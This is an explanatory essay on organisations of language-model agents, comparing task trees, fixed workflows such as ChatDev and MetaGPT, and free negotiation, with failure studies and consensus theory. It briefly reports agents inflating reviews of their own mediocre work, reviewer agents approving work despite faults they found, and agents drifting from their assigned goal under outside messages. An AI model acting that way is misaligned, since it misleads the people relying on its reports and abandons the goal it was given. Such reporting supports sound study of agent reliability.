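# Organisations of language-model agents: task trees, fixed workflows and free negotiation

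## What an organisation of agents is, and the claim about its two failures

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and chooses again, until it reports the task done or hits a limit. An organisation of agents is several agents working on one project, with some arrangement for deciding which agent does which part. A manager agent may assign the work, the developer may write the order of steps into the program beforehand, or the agents may divide the work among themselves by exchanging messages.

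The terminology is not quite settled. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a widely used developers' guide from December 2024, reserves "workflow" for systems in which language models follow "predefined code paths" and "agent" for models that direct their own steps. In practice the two mix, since a developer can fix the order of the steps and put an agent inside each one.

People now give these systems long jobs. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Spine* that in May 2026 about one in four sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had submitted a request that would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

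### Why one agent struggles with a long project

The simplest organisation is a single agent, so anyone who proposes a larger one has to explain why one agent is not enough. One reason is context, the text given to the model at each call. *StateTape* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps its whole history uses tokens (word fragments) on that history again with every later request. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software-repair tasks.

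The longer history also makes the model worse. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models on hard search questions and found that they gave up, or offered a wrong answer they had flagged as doubtful, long before their context was full. On one set of questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended that way. Prompting it to keep searching barely changed the figure, which fell to 57.8%. Giving parts of the search to sub-agents that return only a summary helped, but unevenly. It raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of the seven remedies tested on that model, and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 57.5%, the worst of the seven.

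Agents can also drift, which means departing from the goal they started with. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them a stream of messages urging them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal for all 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which an older, weaker model had already drifted, many of them continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The second finding is more worrying for organisations, because their agents often take over work from one another.

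Mistakes also accumulate. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the histories of seven open-source projects as 98 development milestones, in which later work depends on code the agent itself wrote earlier. Frontier models from early 2026 scored above 80% on isolated tasks, but none scored above 38.03% in this test. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate but failed to keep the old ones working, and unrepaired faults spread into later work until progress stalled.

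These findings may not stay true as models change. In a March 2026 post on building long-running applications, an engineer at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, so the system had to clear the context and start a fresh agent. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly did not do this. Its successor, Opus 4.6, built software for over two hours without the division into short stages that Opus 4.5 had needed.

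### Dividing, assigning and reviewing

Suppose a web shop has to move to a new payment provider. A person or an agent splits the project into parts, and splits those again until each piece is small enough for one agent:

```
Move the shop to the new provider
├── Taking payments
│   ├── 1. payment module
│   └── 2. checkout page              starts after 1
├── Refunds
│   ├── 3. refund function            starts after 1
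│   └── 4. customer-service screen    starts after 3
└── 5. full test and switch-over      starts after 2 and 4
```

This is a task tree. The lines show which task is part of which, and the notes on the right show dependencies, which are rules that one task may not start until another has been accepted. The numbered tasks alone, with an arrow for each dependency, form a workflow graph in which 1 leads to 2 and 3, 3 leads to 4, and 2 and 4 both lead to 5. An orchestrator is an agent that divides the work, hands it out and collects the results (some systems call it a coordinator, planner or manager). Workers are the agents that carry out the numbered tasks.

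The drawing also shows how much time extra agents can save. If every numbered task takes an hour, one agent needs five hours. Two agents need four, because one can build the checkout page while the other writes the refund function. A third agent saves no more time, because the chain 1, 3, 4, 5 takes four hours however many agents are available.

A fixed workflow is a workflow graph that the developer sets before the project is known and that does not change during the project. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reusable template from the graph that a particular run uses. Every run has such a graph, but a system counts as dynamic only if it chooses or revises some of the graph for that run.

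After tasks 1 and 2 are finished and accepted, the worker on task 3 discovers that the new provider cannot do partial refunds. A customer who returns one item out of three can get all of the money back or none of it. The shop could refund the whole order and charge again for the two items the customer kept, but then the finished checkout page would have to be changed to ask for consent to a second charge. It could pay the difference in store credit. It could also keep the old provider running just for refunds, which would largely defeat the purpose of switching. The choice probably belongs to the shop's owner, who is not included in the plan.

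Whatever its shape, an organisation has to decompose the project, assign the pieces and review the results, and the refund problem makes all three harder. For decomposition, the Anthropic engineer used a planning agent that expanded a sentence or so into a full specification. The engineer told it to avoid detailed technical instructions, fearing that an early mistake would spread to everything built on it. A planner that writes "call the provider's partial-refund function" into task 3 has made that mistake before any code exists.

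In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that whoever delegates a task must transfer authority and responsibility for it, match it to the worker's abilities and monitor progress. In the shop, somebody needs the authority to reopen the checkout page, and the worker on task 3 may well lack it. Systems also differ in whether workers outlast their tasks. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner creates sub-agents for one goal and discards them afterwards, but its own simulated firm has standing roles that exist before any work arrives.

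The Anthropic engineer found that agents asked to judge their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. Giving the judging to a separate agent helped, mainly because a developer can tune a separate judge to be sceptical. The tuning took several rounds; early versions found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. Many systems add a review gate, a rule that other tasks may use a result only after a reviewer has accepted it.

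None of this strictly requires more than one agent. Xiang and colleagues modified Codex so that a single agent opens a subtask, works on it, closes it and carries only the result back into the larger task. Using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 98 SWE-Milestone goals, ordinary Codex fully resolved 14, a version that delegated subtasks to child agents resolved 17, and the single agent with its task tree resolved 19. The difference of two milestones is too small to support much of a conclusion. The single-agent tree cost 32.4% less than ordinary Codex and 73.7% less than the delegating version, which implies that delegation was about 2.6 times as expensive as ordinary Codex. On one milestone, the parent agent made fourteen attempts to create child agents and twelve calls to wait for them. Much of the apparent benefit of an organisation may therefore come from a tidy task tree, which a single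 agent can use.

### The claim

In April 2026, researchers from Huawei and several universities published OneManCompany, a framework that runs agents as though they were employees of a firm. To motivate the design, they argue that existing frameworks typically either hard-code a workflow graph or let agents negotiate freely, and that neither approach scales, because "fixed workflows cannot adapt to novel projects" and unconstrained negotiation comes with "no convergence guarantees".

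The claim is general, but the paper's comparison lists ten systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which pass software work along a set sequence of roles, and AutoGen and LangGraph, which are toolkits for connecting agents. The researchers did not test any of them. Their one benchmark compares OneManCompany with single models in a minimal agent loop and with commercial coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code. It includes no rival team with a fixed workflow and no group of negotiating agents. The claim about how other systems are designed may still be right, but the paper's test scores are not evidence for or against it.

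The two halves of the claim also need different evidence. "Cannot adapt" describes behaviour, so one fixed workflow that coped with an unfamiliar project would count against it. "No convergence guarantees" means that there is no proof of convergence, which would still be true if a thousand negotiations ended well. A developer also can't infer from it how often negotiations end badly.

Whether a fixed workflow can adapt also depends on how much its graph leaves open. Suppose the shop's developer has set up three steps (design, code, test), with an arrow from a failed test back to the coding step. The graph has no step for consulting the owner, and the workflow cannot add one. But the agent in the coding step can notice the refund problem and rewrite the code to refund in full and charge again. The work has then changed although the graph has not, so people who claim that fixed workflows cannot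 adapt need to say whether they mean the graph or the work.

In its review of earlier research, the OneManCompany paper contrasts hard-coding with what it calls a growing body of work on systems that "adapt decomposition at runtime but without formal completion guarantees", rather than with free negotiation. The paper's original criticism doesn't cover these systems, because they neither hard-code the work nor leave it to free negotiation.

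Tomašev and colleagues also worry about rigidity. They write that existing methods of delegation rely on simple heuristics and do not adapt to changing conditions or handle unexpected failures robustly, though they are proposing a framework and have no experiment to support this claim either. They also draw on contingency theory, a school of management research which holds that no one structure is best everywhere, and that rigid hierarchies suit stable conditions while uncertain ones call for coordination that can change. Anthropic's guide similarly recommends that developers use predefined workflows for well-defined tasks, where they bring predictability, and an orchestrator where nobody can foresee the subtasks. On this view, a fixed workflow that breaks on a novel project was used for the wrong kind of task, and it would be useful to know how novel a project has to be before the workflow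 breaks.

### Stopping, agreeing, deadlock and getting it right

Convergence here means that the agents' plans or answers settle on one outcome and stay there. It differs from termination, which means only that the process stops, whether or not it achieved anything.

It is easy to make a group of agents stop. Microsoft's documentation for AutoGen lists a built-in rule that ends a group chat after a set number of messages. If the shop's agents have twenty messages to settle the refund problem, they will stop at around twenty (the rule runs after each reply, and one reply can hold several messages), quite possibly with two of them in favour of store credit and one against. They would then have stopped without agreeing. Agents can also reach agreement and still keep sending messages, for example to praise the plan. Strictly speaking, free negotiation has no rule that forces an end, so a developer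 who adds a message limit is no longer using free negotiation, and the limit does nothing to help the agents agree.

OneManCompany does not guarantee convergence either, although its designers find that property missing in free negotiation. Under stated conditions, the framework guarantees termination and freedom from deadlock, but they concede that convergence depends on the judgment of the human in charge.

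Deadlock is a state in which tasks wait for one another in a circle. Suppose the agents choose to refund in full and charge again. The checkout worker waits to hear what information each order must store for this, and the refund worker waits to see what information the new checkout page stores, so neither can start. A timer may still end the run, so a deadlocked project can terminate. Avoiding deadlock also does not guarantee that a project will terminate, because agents that are never blocked can keep revising the plan every hour for as long as the budget lasts.

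Agents that agree with each other and finish on time can still get the work wrong. They might all agree on the second charge, finish on schedule with nothing blocked, and then find that the provider does not allow a shop to charge a card again without the customer present. No rule about messages or waiting would have caught that, but a test purchase with one returned item would have, if somebody had thought to include it in task 5. Other mistakes are harder to test for, such as a refund policy that works as designed but that customers hate. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "verifiability" for how difficult and costly it is to check a result, and treat it as a property of the task. A better arrangement of agents can ensure that a check takes place, but it cannot make every result easy to check.

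## ChatDev and MetaGPT: software teams with a fixed order of work

ChatDev and MetaGPT are probably the best-known of the fixed workflows that OneManCompany criticises. Both appeared in the summer of 2023 and imitate a small software company staffed by language models. A user types a request of a line or two, and agents with job titles such as architect or programmer work on it in turn to produce a program. They follow the waterfall model, an old method of software development in which a team finishes the design before writing the code, and finishes the code before testing it.

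ChatDev and MetaGPT are outdated by the standards of 2026, and were built on far weaker models than developers use now. They are still useful here because their order of work is so simple that we can see exactly where an unexpected discovery would get stuck.

### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing. Design is a single subtask. In coding, agents write the program and then fill in whatever the first draft left out. In testing, an agent reads the code for faults, and then the program runs and agents deal with the errors. These five subtasks always follow the same order, and the researchers call this sequence a chat chain.

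Two agents work on each subtask by talking to each other. One gives instructions and the other, the assistant, proposes solutions. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later paper that builds on ChatDev, describes seven roles in the system, including a chief executive and a chief technology officer, who can be paired in the design phase. When the two agents agree, the assistant marks its answer as the solution. Otherwise, the conversation stops after ten rounds, or after two revisions that leave the code unchanged.

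Only the solution goes on to the next phase. This keeps the agents' context short, but the tester doesn't see the options that the designers rejected. ChatDev encourages the assistant to ask for details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers, but the assistant can only ask its partner in the current conversation.

To evaluate ChatDev, Qian and colleagues compiled 1,200 short descriptions of programs in 40 subcategories, covering areas such as games, education and work. A language model generated the descriptions from existing examples, and people refined them. The researchers compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step, and ran all three on ChatGPT-3.5. They used three measures: completeness, the share of programs that contain no placeholder where code should be; executability, the share that compile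 and run; and consistency, a computed similarity between the text of the request and the code. They multiplied the three to get a score they call quality.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |

Nearly all of ChatDev's lead comes from executability, which has some value, but none of the measures tests whether a program does what the user wanted. A Snake game could contain no placeholders, start without an error and use all the right words even if the snake passed through walls. The researchers also ran side-by-side comparisons, in which people preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's 88% of the time and GPT-4 preferred them 57% of the time.

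The researchers also stopped the chain early to see what each step contributed. Quality was 0.251 after the first draft of the code. The completion step raised it to 0.369, the review to 0.372 and the test to 0.395. The review took up more of the agents' conversation than any other step but barely raised quality. It increased executability from 0.74 to 0.81, but completeness fell by almost as large a proportion. Removing the role descriptions from the agents' instructions reduced quality to 0.221, a larger drop than from removing any step after the first draft. Qian and colleagues noticed, for instance, that a programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, but without that instruction wrote programs that ran only from the command line.

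### MetaGPT: a chain of documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, distrusted conversation. They compared it to the game of Chinese whispers, in which a message gets more distorted each time someone passes it on, and they had their agents exchange documents in set formats instead. Their imitation company has five roles:

```
Product Manager    requirements document
      ↓
Architect          list of files, data structures, interfaces
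      ↓
Project Manager    list of coding tasks
      ↓
Engineer           code  (runs it, and retries up to 3 times)
      ↓
QA Engineer        tests
```

The documents go into a shared pool. Each role watches the pool for the kinds of document it needs and starts work only once it has all of them. Only the Engineer has its own loop. It writes tests, runs the code against them and tries to fix what fails, until the code passes or it has used its three retries.

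The paper's appendix follows one request through the whole chain. The user asks for a program "such that you can draw an image with it", but the Product Manager writes that the boss requires a colour meter, a tool that displays the colour values of whatever is under the mouse. The Architect designs a colour meter and writes, in a field reserved for anything unclear, that the requirement is clear. The Engineer's sample code is a colour picker, and the QA Engineer tests the colour picker. The appendix ends with a picture of a working drawing program, so Hong and colleagues may have mixed up documents from two runs. If they did not, this is an example of how an early mistake can pass through a chain in which every role does its own job properly.

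On standard programming exercises MetaGPT did very well for its time. With GPT-4 it solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short exercises, and 87.7% of MBPP, a set of 427. The researchers' baseline was the 67% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone on HumanEval. But they also ran GPT-4 alone themselves, and when they merely extracted the code from its replies before marking them, it averaged 81.2%. Letting the Engineer run its code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that step it would have scored about 81.7%. On exercises this short, the imitation company seems to have added next to nothing, and running the code accounted for almost the whole gain. (A short exercise hardly needs an architect, so this isn't much of a criticism of the design.)

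The more relevant test used seven small projects: five games, including Snake and Flappy Bird, a program to process Excel data and one to manage records. People scored each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's, and each project took it 541 seconds on average, compared with 762. MetaGPT used more tokens, 31,255 to ChatDev's 19,292, but also wrote over three times as much code. In another test, on only two tasks, an Engineer working alone scored 1.0, and the score rose to 4.0 when a Product Manager, an Architect and a Project Manager worked before it.

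Each team of researchers found that its own system easily beat the other team's. They used different projects and measures, and the choice of model probably mattered too. On five of its own projects, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5, and the ChatDev tests used GPT-3.5. Neither result is a good guide to whether agents work better by exchanging documents or by talking.

The size of the projects matters more for the claim about novelty. MetaGPT's programs averaged 251 lines, and ChatDev's averaged 144 in its own paper. Every project started from an empty folder, and its request never changed. Qian and colleagues wrote that agents given a vague request for an information system might build one that uses fixed placeholder values instead of consulting a database. They considered the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications. Hong and colleagues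 also conceded that real applications remained difficult. The evaluations did not include an unfamiliar project, so we can't judge from them how a fixed workflow copes with one.

### The payment project on the assembly line

The argument that fixed workflows can't adapt has to rest mostly on how they work, which is easier to see by following the web shop's payment project through MetaGPT's chain.

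The Product Manager receives a one-line request to move the shop to the new payment provider. It writes a requirements document that lists taking payments, full refunds and partial refunds, because shops generally need all three. The Architect turns this into files and interfaces, including a refund function that takes an order number and an amount. The Project Manager turns each file into a task. The Engineer writes the payment module and the checkout page, starts on the refund function, and only then discovers that the new provider can't do partial refunds.

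The test for a partial refund fails, so the Engineer revises the code and runs it again, up to three times, but the fault isn't in the code. A loop helps with the kind of problem its designers expected. MetaGPT's designers expected faulty code, so they put a loop around the coding step. They did not add one that would send the problem back to the Architect, who could change the interface, or to the Product Manager, who could drop the requirement.

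The chain also has no step for asking the shop's owner what to do instead. Other steps were missing from the start. MetaGPT builds new programs, so no role reads the shop's existing code, trains the customer-service staff or decides which night to switch providers. The developer could add all of these steps, but would have to know in advance that such a project was coming.

Suppose the Engineer decides by itself to refund in full and charge again. That reopens the finished checkout page, a task the Project Manager had defined on the assumption that checkout and refunds were unrelated. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which used MetaGPT's original 2023 code as a baseline, identifies the fixed plan as the main restriction. The planning roles decide which files to write, what goes into each and in what order, and nobody can revise those decisions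 once coding begins. The Engineer can't act on facts discovered only during coding, such as two functions needing the same helper, or a file not containing the bug that the plan assigns to it.

This makes the word "fixed" a little misleading for MetaGPT. Its developers fixed the order of the roles, but the Project Manager draws up a new task list for every project. The division of work is specific to the payment project, but it is made too early, before any agent has tried to make a refund.

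ChatDev would run into trouble at a different point. Its programmer and reviewer would discuss the refund function for up to ten rounds, and they might well have the better discussion because they can question each other. But the design phase would be over, so they could no longer consult its participants. If the programmer made no further changes, the conversation would end and the project would move on to testing.

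The project would not necessarily stop in either system. More likely, it would produce a program that looks finished. The QA Engineer writes its tests from the same documents as the other agents use, and if it tests against an imitation of the provider (as developers often do, to avoid moving real money), the imitation will make partial refunds without error. A customer who has returned one shirt out of three will then be the first to find the fault.

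A stronger model might avoid some of this by reading the provider's documentation while it writes the requirements, so that the whole chain works from correct facts. This would reduce the number of late discoveries but would not help with those that remain.

### What a fixed order does well

The best example of a fixed order that works is Agentless, a bug-repair system described in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Agentless always finds the faulty code first, then writes a repair, then checks it. The survey reports that this was more effective than letting agents plan their own steps. A fixed order suits bug repair because, although every bug is different, a developer can be fairly sure in advance that each will need these three stages.

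A fixed order also makes the worst case easy to predict. ChatDev has five subtasks of at most ten rounds each, so a run takes at most fifty rounds of conversation, plus the clarifying questions within them. The developer doesn't need the agents to agree on when to stop. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the average program took about two and a half minutes and 23,000 tokens. GPT-Engineer, a single agent, used less than a third of the tokens and less than a ninth of the time, so a fixed team saves time and tokens only in comparison with teams that talk more.

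A fixed order of work also helps when the work is repeated. No agent has to use tokens deciding who does what, and if the developer finds that the reviewer keeps missing the same kind of fault, one change to the reviewer's instructions improves every later run. An organisation that arranges itself anew for each project may not have a reviewer at the same stage next time.

A fixed order of work also makes auditing easier. Whatever the cause of the error in MetaGPT's drawing program, a reader can quickly find where it appeared, because the request mentions drawing and the next document mentions a colour meter. Finding the same error in a long conversation among five agents would take much longer. But a fixed order does not solve every auditing problem. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which discusses ChatDev among earlier systems, says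 that multi-agent software development still lacks a formal pipeline design that people can trace and debug. Hong and colleagues also admit that users found it hard to interrupt MetaGPT's agents or restart them from a chosen point, so someone who spotted the colour meter might have had to run the whole chain again.

However, some evidence suggests that a general-purpose order of work is a poor fit even for ordinary projects. *MetaAgent* (2025) presents a program that designs a team for a given kind of task, with rules about which agent acts in which situation. Its teams beat MetaGPT on five software projects, each scored against a list of requirements. But MetaAgent sets those rules before the team starts work, so its success is better evidence for fitting the workflow to the task, which a human developer can also do, than for changing the workflow halfway through.

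### The Berkeley study of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, provides the largest body of evidence on how such teams go wrong. The researchers collected traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a run, and sorted the failures in them into types. The seven systems they studied included ChatDev and MetaGPT. The study covers more than fixed workflows, as it also includes HyperAgent and Magentic-One, in which a central agent coordinates the others.

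Annotators first read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without using preset categories. Three of them then independently labelled the same five traces using a first draft of the categories. They agreed little, scoring 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote, merged and split the categories, agreement on new traces rose to 0.88. The final version, called MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups, compared with 18 types in four groups in the project's earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*

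The researchers gave the categories to OpenAI's model o1, which labelled most of the traces in the final collection. Its labels matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.77. The published dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 labelled traces and a separate file of 19 traces from the study of agreement among human annotators. The agreement between o1 and the experts is respectable, but the shares below reflect o1's labelling errors as well as the agents' errors.

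The table shows each failure type's share of all the failures found, first in the April 2025 version of the paper, which covers a little over 200 traces, and then in the October version, which covers 1,642.

| Type of failure | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **41.8%** | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 0.5% | 1.5% |
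| Repeating steps already done | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Losing the conversation history | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **36.9%** | **32.3%** |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Drifting off the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Withholding information | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
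| Acting against one's own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Checking the work** | **21.3%** | **23.5%** |
| Ending too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| A check that reaches the wrong verdict | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The pattern of failures stayed broadly the same when the number of traces increased eightfold, although the share for failing to ask for clarification fell by almost half. The shares count failures without weighting them by their consequences, even though one wrong verdict from a reviewer can ruin the project and a repeated step wastes only a little money.

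Cemri and colleagues also found that ChatDev produced a correct program for 33.3% of the requests in a set of small programming projects, and MetaGPT for 40.0%. In ChatDev's own evaluation, 88% of programs ran. The results probably differ mainly because the two evaluations used different measures, since a chess program, for example, can run and still allow illegal moves.

MetaGPT had fewer failures of system design and coordination than ChatDev but more failures in checking work. The difference in checking makes sense, since ChatDev spends two of its five subtasks on review and testing. Both systems follow a fixed order of work, so that alone can't explain why they failed in different ways.

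The researchers then tried to repair ChatDev. They first rewrote the agents' instructions, so that, for example, only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, and the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, they changed the graph from a one-way chain to a loop, so that the work could repeat until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmer had addressed all the reviewers' points, or until it reached a limit on the number of rounds. That version reached 40.6%.

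The three percentages correspond to only 8, 11 and 13 projects out of 32, so the difference of two projects between new instructions and a new graph could easily be luck. It is also unclear what the last version tested. The paper's main text credits the total gain of 15.6 points to an added step that checks the program against the user's goal, while an appendix credits it to the loop. Both may be right, since a check is of little use if the work can't be sent back for changes, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

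If the loop did help, the critics of fixed workflows are partly right, because the original order was too rigid even for small, familiar programs. But the repaired version is still a fixed workflow, since a developer added the loop in advance.

### Which failures come from the rigid order

Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from the design of the organisation rather than the limits of individual agents, and they conjecture that better models won't be enough to remove them. The claim about fixed workflows is narrower, and testing it means finding out how many of the 14 failure types would go away if the agents could rearrange their own work.

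Four of them could plausibly result from a missing step or arrow. An agent may fail to ask for clarification because the graph gives it nobody to ask, as in the refund problem. It may ignore another agent's input because that input arrives after its own step is over. A project can end too early because it has reached the last step, and it can go unchecked because the developer included no check. In the October figures, these four add up to 23.1% of failures. The share actually caused by missing steps or arrows is presumably lower, since agents often fail to ask questions even when they can.

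Four other types, which together account for 41.5%, could happen to a single agent working alone: disobeying the task specification, drifting off the task, acting against its own reasoning and reaching the wrong verdict when it checks the work. No arrangement of agents rules these out. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for MAST's types in runs of investigative agents that used newer models. Wrong verdicts separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash, they appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

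The remaining six types depend on the organisation, but hardly on how rigid it is. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation depend on the agents sharing one process, and do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context. Not knowing when to stop depends on stopping rules, which fixed workflows tend to have and free conversations tend to lack, so loosening the order of work might well make that problem worse.

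This sorting is rough, and someone else could reasonably move two or three of the types. It also omits some failures. *MASLab* (2025), which reimplemented many multi-agent methods in a common code base, found that agents often fail because they don't give their answer in the required format. This caused 57% of the failures in AgentVerse, a system that first recruits a team of agents for the task, when a fairly small model ran it on a set of mathematics problems. Researchers have also begun to look for MAST's types in teams with flexible structures, for example in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026). This would make little sense if the types were specific to fixed workflows.

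The Berkeley study can't settle the matter for a more basic reason. None of its 14 failure types describes a plan that was sensible at first and that nobody could change when it stopped being sensible, so an annotator who came across the refund problem would have had to file it under something else. The researchers also deliberately gave each system the kind of task it was built for. ChatDev was asked to write small programs and still failed on two out of three. Rigidity in the face of novelty can hardly explain most of those failures. It might explain much of what would happen on a novel project, but the study did not include any.

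### What ChatDev's designers did next

Hong and colleagues conceded in the MetaGPT paper that human companies often do not fix in advance how people work together, and that a team's procedure may change during the work. ChatDev's designers went further and built two successors with other structures.

The first is MacNet, which they presented in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). It arranges agents in any directed acyclic graph, meaning a network of one-way arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. The graph can be a chain like ChatDev's, a tree or an irregular web. MacNet has no central manager. As *G-Memory* (2025) describes it, extra agents on the arrows read what one worker has produced and write instructions for the next. Work still can't return to an earlier agent, which MacNet's designers regard as an advantage because they don't have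 to design a way out of endless loops. A year later the Berkeley researchers got their best result with ChatDev by adding a loop and limiting the number of rounds.

In the payment project, MacNet could have separate agents build the checkout page and the refund function in parallel, and another agent combine them. If the combining agent noticed that refunds required a change to the checkout page, it would have to make the change itself, because no arrow leads back to the agent that wrote the page.

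The second successor gives up the predetermined order. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025), the group introduced Puppeteer, in which an orchestrator looks at the state of the work and chooses which agent acts next. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, so it learned over many runs which choices tended to work well. Puppeteer did better on nearly all the tasks they tried than fixed workflows and other multi-agent systems running on the same model. It belongs with the systems that change their graph at run time, and its designers had made this move away from fixed workflows a year before OneManCompany's complaint appeared.

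Puppeteer's orchestrator could call the checkout programmer back after the discovery about refunds, which neither 2023 system can do. But it can only choose among the agents it has. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the training changes only the orchestrator, so the existing pool of agents limits what the system can gain. For example, if no agent in the pool can ask the shop's owner a question, the orchestrator cannot get an answer by changing the order of turns.

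## Agents left to agree among themselves

OneManCompany also criticises systems in which agents divide the work by talking until they agree. A small example shows how even cooperative agents can fail to agree.

### Two obliging agents

Suppose the web shop's checkout worker and refund worker have to save prices in the same format. Format X uses pence and format Y uses pounds, and either would do. The checkout worker starts with X and the refund worker with Y. Each notices the mismatch and switches to whatever the other used last:

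```
Round              1    2    3    4    5
Checkout worker    X    Y    X    Y    X
Refund worker      Y    X    Y    X    Y
```

If two agents disagree and each switches to the other's choice at the same moment, they will keep swapping forever, even if every message arrives. If they took turns, they would agree after the first switch.

Chance can also break the pattern. Suppose each agent tosses a coin before every round and switches only on heads. They agree if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of 1/2. If both switch or neither does, they still disagree. Agreement takes two rounds on average. The probability that they still disagree after five rounds is 1/32, or about 3%, and after twenty rounds it is about one in a million. They are almost certain to agree eventually, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees it.

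If two agents disagree and each switches to the other's position with probability *p*, the chance of agreement in a round is 2*p*(1−*p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/2, as with a fair coin. Language models tend to be agreeable, and two copies of one model with the same instructions tend to react alike, so a *p* of 0.9 may be more realistic. The chance of agreement is then only 18% per round, and the agents still disagree after five rounds 37% of the time. The results are the same for two agents that rarely switch, with a *p* of 0.1.

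A developer could also prevent the problem with one line of instructions, such as "the worker with the lower task number keeps its format". This works immediately, but only for disagreements the developer anticipated.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that every protocol by which computers agree on a yes or a no might run for ever if even one of them can fail. This seems to be a problem for negotiating agents too. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the proof settled a dispute that had occupied researchers for five to ten years.

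The University of Rochester lecture notes *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* list three requirements for a protocol: every working participant decides in finite time, they all decide the same thing, and one of them proposed it. The proof assumes that every message arrives eventually but can take any length of time, and that one participant may stop without warning. It also assumes that the participants follow deterministic rules, so the same messages always produce the same behaviour.

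Under these conditions, an agent can't tell why another has gone silent. If the checkout worker has sent nothing for an hour, it may have crashed or it may be running a long test. The refund worker could wait, but it will wait forever if the checkout worker has crashed. It could also go ahead, but then the checkout worker may come back with a different decision.

Fischer and colleagues showed that every such protocol has an open starting point, meaning one from which both yes and no are still possible. They also showed that from any open situation, some order of message deliveries leads to another open one. Repeating this step gives an endless run that never reaches a decision, even though every message is eventually delivered.

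Agents that use timeouts or chance fall outside these assumptions. Fischer and colleagues noted that solutions already existed for systems in which messages arrive within a known time. With such a limit, an agent can safely treat prolonged silence as failure. A timeout based on a guess is less safe, because a slow agent may return after the others have continued without it. Computer scientists have also known since the 1980s of protocols that use random choices to reach agreement with probability 1, much as the two coin-tossing agents do. Language-model agents' replies are usually somewhat random, but not necessarily in a way that helps them agree.

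The theorem also shows only what can happen, not how often. It isn't an argument for managers, because workers whose orchestrator goes silent face the same dilemma and may end up with two if they appoint a new one too soon. It also doesn't explain the swapping agents, which never crash and whose messages always arrive on time. OneManCompany's claim about missing guarantees is simpler to justify, because free negotiation has no rule from which anyone could derive a guarantee.

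### Rules that make a negotiation end

Researchers were designing negotiations with such rules decades before language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described one for sharing out tasks among computers, with a network of sensors as the example. In the web shop it might work as follows:

1. The agent responsible for refunds announces the task "write the refund function", with a description, the skills required, what a bid should contain and a deadline for bids.
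2. Agents that are able to do the task reply with bids, for example "two hours, and I have already read the provider's documentation".
3. At the deadline, the announcing agent picks a bid and awards the task.
4. The winner does the work and reports back.

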